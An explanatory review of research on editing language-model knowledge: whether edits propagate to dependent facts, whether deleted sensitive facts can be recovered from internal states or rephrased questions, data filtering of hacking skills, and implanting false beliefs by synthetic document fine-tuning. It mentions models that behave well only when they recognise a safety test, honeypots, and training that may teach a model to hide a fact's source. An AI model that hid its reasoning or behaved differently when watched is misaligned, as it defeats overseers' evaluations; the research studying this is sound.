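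The evidence against this worry is now stronger, at least for information in a prompt. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) found that larger and more capable models follow Bayes' rule more closely. Filbry and colleagues gave models the rules of an invented world of proteins, starting probabilities and a series of experimental results. The models updated badly without step-by-step reasoning, but recent models that used it came close to the exact answers in the simple version of the task. Gemini 2.5 Pro also did well on a harder version once it could run code.

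Training can improve updating too. Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*, studied models that recommend flights after observing a user's choices. A model trained to copy a Bayesian assistant agreed with the assistant's best recommendation 84% of the time, compared with 69% for a model trained on the user's true choices and 33% for guessing. The second model improved when the researchers transferred the first model's internal beliefs into it, so the first model's training had changed more than its final answers.

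None of this shows that a weight edit uses the same ability. These models revise their beliefs about something in the current conversation, while an edit has to hold in every conversation. When Filbry and colleagues asked related questions in separate conversations, the answers violated basic laws of probability in over half the scenarios for almost every model and law. When the questions were asked in the same conversation, the rate fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one scenario in 30 for Gemma-4-31B.

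### The case for not editing at all

In *Emptying the Ocean with a Spoon*, Pinter and Elhadad (2023) argue that developers should not rely on editing to keep models accurate. A language model learns to produce plausible text, so if most people write that Los Angeles is the capital of California, we should expect the model to do the same. Some questions, such as which agency faked the moon landing, have no right answer that an editor could insert. There are also too many facts to edit. Wikidata, a free online database, listed over 107 million notable items in October 2023, and anyone who edits only the important ones has to decide which those are.

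They also argue that consistent editing is computationally hard. A model that learns that Jack Depp is Johnny Depp's son should also infer that he is Lily-Rose Depp's brother, and each inference can lead to more. For some symbolic systems, keeping beliefs consistent is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm stays fast on every large case. This is a reason to expect imperfect edits, but they could still be useful, since people also manage with only roughly consistent beliefs.

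Pinter and Elhadad would rather store facts in an outside source that the model consults, where correcting a fact is as simple as changing a database. They would reserve model editing for research into how models work and for robustness checks. *Knowledge Updating?* (2025) similarly proposes that models reason over relevant information in the prompt instead. Pinter and Elhadad acknowledge that retrieval has difficulties too. GPT-3 often gave an outdated answer even when given newer information.

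Hase and colleagues reply that editing remains necessary because models in use have to learn new facts, and people need to control individual beliefs in them. They state a need but don't show that editing can meet it. For ordinary updates, retrieval may well be the better choice. Their reply is more convincing for information that developers want to remove, because correcting the database a model retrieves from leaves the old information in the model's weights.

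### A world with known right answers

To measure how far edits fall short, Hase and colleagues built a world in which they could calculate the right response to each edit. They took people, places and other entities from Wikidata and decided which facts would depend on which. For example, a person's school affects their likely occupation, and place of birth affects citizenship. From 100,000 facts they generated a corpus of 204 million tokens. It contains ten noisy sentences about each fact, at least six of which give the most likely answer. It also contains sentences with "and", "or", "not", "true" and "false". They trained a transformer with 83 million parameters from scratch on this corpus until it had memorised over 90% of the facts.

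A separate Bayesian model supplies the right answers by counting sentences. It starts with one imaginary sighting of every possibility:

P(school) = (1 + sightings of that school) / (number of schools + all sightings)

Suppose there are four possible schools, and the corpus has ten sentences that place Arthur at the old one. The old school's probability is (1 + 10) / (4 + 10) = 11/14, about 0.79, and the new school's is 1/14, about 0.07. An edit then adds evidence for the new school equivalent to 1,000 such sentences, which raises its probability to (1 + 1,000) / (4 + 10 + 1,000) = 1001/1014, about 0.99. The old school's probability falls to about 0.01.

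To find Arthur's likely occupation, the Bayesian model averages over the schools he might have attended:

P(occupation) = sum over schools of P(occupation at that school) × P(school)

Suppose architects make up 80% of people from the old school, 5% from the new one and 20% from each of the others, while politicians make up 10%, 70% and 20%. Before the edit, Arthur is an architect with probability 0.66 and a politician with probability 0.16. After it, these probabilities are 0.06 and 0.69. Although the edit concerned only his school, a language model that updated in the same way would change its answer about his occupation from architect to politician.

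Each edit in the experiments used a smaller weight, just large enough to raise the new answer's probability to at least 0.95. In Arthur's case that would take 246 sightings. The editing method, much like ROME, was a form of fine-tuning that made a rank-one change to matrices in the MLP layers over 40 training steps.

These are the results for edits after which the Bayesian model's answer to the downstream question changed:

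| Measure | Before edit | After edit |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the edited fact | 90% | 100% |
| Accuracy on the downstream fact | 97% | 1% |
| Average error in the downstream probability | 0.34 | 0.59 |
| Accuracy on the same relation for another subject | 91% | 90% |

Accuracy here means agreement with the Bayesian model's most likely answer. The right answer changed and the model seems to have kept the old one, so the drop from 97% to 1% probably does not mean that the edit damaged the model's memory. In one example, the researchers edited the model to give a woman named Grace Stone Coates a different university. Her most likely occupation should then have changed from Hollywood producer to politician, but the model did not make that inference. It completed the sentence about her new university correctly, but still did not rate that statement as true.

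Edits did much better at correcting facts that the model had failed to learn, fixing every error and leaving 97% of the downstream answers right. This is closer to what developers want, but it is an easier test because all the downstream answers were right before the edits.

### How much the test proves

Hase and colleagues tested only one editing method on a tiny model, and they acknowledge that a larger model might do better. The model was also incoherent before the edits. Its probabilities for a statement and its negation missed the required total of 1 by 0.22 on average, and editing raised this only to 0.23. Editing did widen the gap between the probabilities the model gave when completing a sentence and when rating it true, from 0.38 to 0.53. The original model therefore accounts for most of the logical failures, while the downstream failures come from the edits.

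The Bayesian standard is also open to dispute. According to the paper's appendix, sentences about a person's own occupation count only towards the statistics for everyone from the same school, with no special weight for that person. But someone who had read several times that Coates was a Hollywood producer would probably still think so after learning that she had attended a different university. Judged that way, the language model's answer was reasonable, even though it was marked wrong.

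In the test's defence, its invented world does work this way. The program that wrote the corpus drew each person's occupation from the distribution for their school, with no other individual differences. But the language model could memorise everyone's occupation without discovering this rule, and nothing in the corpus showed what happens when a person's school changes. The 1% figure is good evidence that the edits did not carry over to facts that depended on them in this world, but weaker evidence that the model was irrational, since a different Bayesian model might have kept some of the old answers. Hase and colleagues note that the choice of Bayesian model is open.

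### Edits in larger models

Studies of larger models have found the same failure with less disputable consequences, such as the family relationships in the Depp example. RippleEdits, a benchmark by Cohen and colleagues, contains 5,000 edits with questions about related facts. *Memory in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, reports that methods for editing the weights scored below 50% on these questions, and that putting the new fact in the prompt worked better. Diffusion language models, which fill in masked text instead of writing one token after another, have the same problem. In *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026), two such models scored only 0.33 and 0.50 on logical consequences, even among edits that had succeeded.

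Edits may succeed less often than they appear to, even on the facts they directly change. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues found that edits succeeded 38.5% of the time in realistic question answering, compared with 96.8% in earlier reports. *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (2025) reports failures when a question contains a negation, and warns that edits may work through shortcuts that have little to do with meaning.

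Slocum and colleagues provide the best evidence that the failure depends on the method. They inserted 24 false facts into Llama 3.3 70B, a model over 800 times the size of the one in the Wikidata test. One method was AlphaEdit, which, like ROME, makes targeted changes to selected parts of a model. The other was fine-tuning on 40,000 invented documents about a world in which the fact is true, mixed with ordinary web text. They then tested the model on the consequences of each fact. For instance, if cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F, this should affect the code for a smart oven, a bakery's safety rules and an estimate of its maintenance costs.

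AlphaEdit generally failed these tests, while training on documents often succeeded, except with facts that blatantly contradicted basic knowledge. Since the descriptions used to write the documents included likely consequences, the training may have taught some of the answers directly. But some effects went further, as when a false law of gravity changed the model's estimate of astronomers' chances of finding planets around other stars. So the result from the tiny model holds for narrow edits in a much larger one, but not for every way of changing the weights. Slocum and colleagues judged which fact an answer agreed with and did not test whether its probabilities were right, so their success does not show that the model met the Bayesian standard.

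Other researchers try to train the editor itself to handle consequences. *PropMEND* (2025) does this with a hypernetwork, a learned optimizer like the one in Hase's 2021 paper. A good edit must also leave independent facts alone. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) gives the example of an athlete who changes teams, which should alter facts that depend on the team but not the athlete's nationality. Its method skips an edit when a preliminary check suggests that the model would get related facts wrong afterward.

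In *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating* (2026), Zhang, Wang and colleagues measured this kind of damage in four models with 2 to 31 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each model on false facts, such as Lyon being the capital of France, and then asked about facts up to five links away that the model had previously answered correctly. Roughly 35% of these answers became wrong, even where the names involved were not similar. Facts about widely connected entities were the most vulnerable. The study counts any change from the original answer as an error, so a few of the changes may have been legitimate consequences of the edit. Larger models were not more resistant to the spread of errors, and the smallest model was the most resistant.

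## Using edits to delete knowledge or implant beliefs

An edit that fails to correct an outdated fact leaves the model out of date, but if an edit fails to delete a fact, anyone who looks may still be able to find private or dangerous information. In *Can Sensitive Information Be Deleted From LLMs?*, Patil, Hase and Bansal (2023) tested whether editing methods can delete a fact so thoroughly that nobody can recover it from the model.

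### The case for changing the weights

Developers usually keep sensitive information out of a model's answers by training the model to refuse, often with reinforcement learning from human feedback. Patil and colleagues object that clever prompts can get around the refusals, and that even if a model declines to explain how to make a bioweapon, it may still contain that information. Once a developer publishes the weights, people can inspect the model's internal states instead of asking it questions. The law may also require developers to remove someone's personal information on request, and Patil and colleagues doubt that training a model to withhold the information would satisfy that requirement.

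Researchers can also leave the weights alone and change the model's activations, the temporary values it computes while processing a prompt. On AXRP, Hase said he prefers to edit weights because clamping an activation, or holding it at a chosen value, changes nothing for other prompts. A weight edit is permanent, so researchers can check whether it changed the related answers that should change and left the others alone. Hase mentioned a partial exception, a method that permanently strengthens activations associated with truthfulness. That makes sense for a quality that developers want in every answer, but less so for a single fact.

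### When a fact counts as deleted

Patil and colleagues assume that an attacker can draw a list of *B* candidate answers from the edited model. The deletion fails if the true answer is anywhere on the list:

attack success at *B* = facts with the true answer among *B* candidates / all facts tested

Earlier studies had counted an attack as successful only if it produced the right answer on the first try. Patil and colleagues consider that too lenient towards the developer, because a thief can try several passwords and a harasser can write to several possible email addresses. Someone who asked a developer to delete their phone number would probably not be satisfied if it still appeared in a list of ten candidates.

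### Why deleted facts survived

An edit can remove an answer from the model's output but leave traces of it in earlier layers. Researchers can detect these traces with the logit lens, which converts the residual stream after any layer into probabilities for the next word, as if that layer were the last. In edited models, the deleted answer often appeared among the most likely words in the middle layers and disappeared only near the last layer. Edits also don't always carry over to other wordings, so the model may still give the answer to a rephrased question.

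The main experiments used GPT-J and 587 CounterFact facts that the model already knew. Patil and colleagues edited each fact separately with ROME, training the model to answer with the meaningless word "dummy". The edits looked successful by the usual measures, as rewrite scores were above 90% and accuracy on other facts fell by less than a percentage point. But when allowed 20 candidate answers per fact, Patil and colleagues recovered 38% of the deleted answers from the model's internal states and 29% by rephrasing the question. With only one candidate per fact, they recovered 18% from the internal states.

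They then compared edits with different aims. These are the recovery rates for ROME on CounterFact with 20 candidates, using the more successful of two methods for reading internal states:

| Aim of the edit | From internal states | From rephrased questions |
|---|---|---|
| Give a meaningless answer | 38% | 29% |
| Make the true answer less likely | 25% | 23% |
| Give a specific false answer | 99.8% | 20% |
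| Make the true answer less likely, including for rephrasings | 61% | 29% |
| Stop any answer from standing out in the intermediate layers | 2.4% | 28% |

Patil and colleagues highlighted a recovery rate of 89% on ZSRE after they used MEMIT to make the model give a meaningless answer. But the highest rates came from edits that inserted a false answer, the standard task in editing research. On CounterFact, almost every original answer could still be recovered from the model's internal states after these edits. An edit can therefore score well on the usual tests and still leave the old fact in the model.

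The best defence made the word probabilities in the intermediate layers as even as possible. It cut recovery from internal states to 2.4%, but had little effect on recovery through rephrased questions. Including rephrasings in the edit helped only if the attacker used exactly the same ones. Stronger edits reduced recovery by rephrasing, but also lowered accuracy on neighbouring facts by almost 28 percentage points. The defence was much less effective with MEMIT, where 39% of the answers remained recoverable from internal states and 51% from rephrased questions.

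Some of the recovered answers may have been lucky guesses. If a question asks for a country, a list of 20 plausible countries will sometimes include the right one even if the model retains no information about the case. Luck is a less likely explanation for the 18% success rate with a single candidate. For someone whose address is on the attacker's list, it also makes little difference whether the address got there by luck.

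Even low recovery rates can matter. Attackers can choose whichever method works best, so the defence that cut one method's recovery rate to 2.4% still left the model exposed to another that recovered information 28% of the time. If a developer deleted the home addresses of 10,000 people, a recovery rate of 2.4% would expose about 240 of them. With dangerous knowledge, a single success may be enough, because the attacker can pass the information on.

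### Retraining and data filtering

Those attacks involved only reading GPT-J's internal states or asking it questions. Anyone who has a model's weights can also train it further, and Guo and colleagues' experiment on athletes showed that retraining on some deleted facts can bring back others. The 2.4% figure is therefore probably too optimistic for a model with public weights.

Developers can also filter the training data so that the model never learns the information. Patil and colleagues argued against this in 2023 because sensitive information may be very hard to remove from the data, and checking whether the removal worked requires expensive retraining. They called model editing "the most promising approach" to deletion. O'Brien and colleagues have since argued in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) that filtering can build tamper-resistant safeguards into open-weight models.

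A recent commercial example is Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model with nearly 3 trillion parameters from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. As Baptista (2026) reports in *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow*, Moonshot removed cyber-related data from the training text and from the environments where the model practised tasks, while trying to preserve its general coding skills. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the results of Moonshot's test of exploiting real software flaws:

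| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the previous model | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the data cuts | 90.5% |

Filtering doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but the released model was still far better at hacking than its predecessor. Moonshot said it aimed only to avoid releasing weights that would push the limits of cyber capability. By that standard, filtering made a difference, since the unfiltered version would have beaten DeepSeek's model and the released version did not. But K3.1 Pro builds on K3, so filtering the later training may not have removed what K3 had already learned about hacking.

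This result does not show how well filtering would work for individual facts. Nobody can work out a stranger's phone number from general knowledge, the way a good programmer can work out much of hacking. If a developer could find every copy of the number in the training data, filtering should therefore remove it more reliably than it removes a skill. But filtering can't help someone who asks for deletion after training, unless the developer retrains the model, so the 2023 claim is most convincing for these late requests. For dangers that developers can foresee, filtering now looks more promising than editing because it doesn't have to undo anything the model has learned.

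### Training a model to believe something false

Developers can also try to replace dangerous knowledge with plausible falsehoods. Sutradhar and Roger (2026) mention this as one of several safety uses for implanted beliefs in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* A model that recognizes a safety test may behave well only during the test, so evaluators may want it to believe that nobody is testing it. Researchers also use implanted beliefs to set up honeypots, which are situations designed to draw out bad behaviour, and to create models with known flaws for testing detection methods.

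The usual technique for implanting a belief is synthetic document fine-tuning, which trains a model on invented documents. A language model lists types of documents that might mention the false fact, such as news articles and textbooks, then writes and revises thousands of examples. In the version that Slocum and colleagues compared with AlphaEdit, each document begins with a special marker, and half of the training texts are ordinary web pages. Without these precautions, the trained model mentions the false fact too often when answering unrelated questions.

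Slocum and colleagues asked whether a model believes such a fact or only repeats it. They proposed that a deep belief should affect related tasks, survive challenges and look like genuine knowledge inside the model. On related tasks, such as the code for the smart oven, a persuasive prompt asserting the false fact often succeeded where AlphaEdit had failed.

In one challenge, Slocum and colleagues told the model that it had just been trained on something false and should answer from common sense and first principles. In another, a second language model spent four turns pointing out contradictions. Prompted models often gave up the false claim, but models trained on documents usually kept it and sometimes tried to convince the other model. Asking a document-trained model to reason for longer, up to about 1,200 tokens, did not consistently weaken the belief either.

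Slocum and colleagues trained probes on the models' internal representations to tell true statements from false ones. After document training, the probes mostly classified the implanted claims as true and the original facts as false. The probes did the same for prompted models, even though those models often abandoned the claims when challenged. This result alone is therefore weak evidence of a lasting belief.

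In a harder test, the same method was used to implant 20 false and 20 true facts in a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B. Probes trained on other topics identified most of the implanted falsehoods. They missed all the falsehoods about events after the model's original training data ended, and three of the five about plausible earlier events. Slocum and colleagues point out that a difference the probes can detect does not necessarily mean the model disbelieves the implanted facts. The invented documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web text, and the probes may have relied on traces of that.

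The comparison is somewhat unfair to AlphaEdit, which changes simple associations such as the one between cakes and 350°F. Slocum and colleagues had to split each detailed story into many one-sentence edits. The edits often lost the context that connected them, and adding more rewrites of each claim did not help. The results show that this kind of editing is a poor way to implant a complex belief, but they are weaker evidence of how well it handles a single simple fact.

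### What document training means for Hase's doubts

Hase and colleagues doubted that a few training steps on one sentence would make a model revise its beliefs. The results for document training are compatible with that doubt, since belief usually appeared only after 2,000 to 10,000 documents, or roughly 1 to 5 million tokens. Paraphrases of a single description worked about as well as varied documents when researchers asked about the fact directly, but much less well when they tested its consequences.

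Document training was least reliable at changing core beliefs, which Hase and colleagues considered the best test of an editing method. A model trained to believe in an inverse cube law of gravity used the law to solve physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to criticize a text stating it. This fits the worry that a model may not have a single set of beliefs to edit.

The evidence is mixed on whether the training resembles rational belief revision. The lower the probability the original model gave a claim, the harder the claim was to implant, and this probability explained almost 60% of the variation on most measures. For one implausible claim, training repeatedly on 2,000 documents instead of on 40,000 different ones lowered the rate of belief from 80% to 50% for the same total amount of training. A rational agent would also need more evidence for an unlikely claim and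 give less weight to repeated copies of the same report. But ordinary training could produce both effects without any weighing of evidence.

The models' treatment of sources looks less rational. A person would normally consider who is making a claim, but these models apparently did not. When Slocum and colleagues rewrote the documents to cite well-known institutions, invented ones or none at all, they found little difference in what the models came to believe. Hase and colleagues had mentioned evidence that models learn more from sources that proved informative earlier in training. The two findings are compatible, because a well-known institution may not have been an informative source in training.

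Implanting a falsehood also does not necessarily delete the truth. In one example, a model trained to believe that cakes bake at 450°F wrote in its reasoning that 350°F was common advice, then chose 450°F. The old answer would count as recoverable by the standard of Patil and colleagues, because it appears in the model's reasoning. Slocum and colleagues did not test whether the original facts could be extracted from their models, so their results do not show that this method can safely remove dangerous knowledge.

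### Side effects and problems of measurement

Newer tests by Sutradhar and Roger found that implanting even one belief can have side effects. They trained 25 copies of the model Qwen3-8B, each on 10,000 documents about a different false fact. They asked the trained models whether various people, places and things were real or fictional, including invented ones such as the Ondari River. The models had lost much of the original's ability to tell the difference. Their scores on three standard tests of knowledge and reasoning had hardly changed, so developers who relied on those tests would miss the damage.

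Training a separate model for each belief is also slow. Sutradhar and Roger therefore trained one model on documents about thousands of false facts, each preceded by a statement of the fact in a marked part of the prompt. They wanted the model to treat any new statement in that position as prior knowledge. They counted an answer as a success only if it relied on the new fact without citing the prompt. Success on simple questions rose from 9% for the original model to 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after 10,000. This model kept most of its ability to distinguish real things from invented ones, but gave up false claims more readily under pressure than models trained on a single fact.

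Reinforcement learning improved some results by rewarding the model for using the fact and never mentioning where it came from. But Sutradhar and Roger warn that this may have taught the model to hide the source without making it believe the fact more. So they translated the activations in the model's middle layers into words and looked for terms such as "false" and "wrong". These terms were common when the original model processed a false claim, but rare in the specially trained model, with or without reinforcement learning. This is better evidence than the answers alone, but it would miss any disbelief that the model does not represent with such words.

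The benefits for safety testing are still uncertain. In early experiments, Sutradhar and Roger used the marked statements to try to change a model's belief about whether it was being tested. This did not clearly work better than putting the same text in an ordinary prompt, partly because the small models they used often acted as if they believed such prompts.
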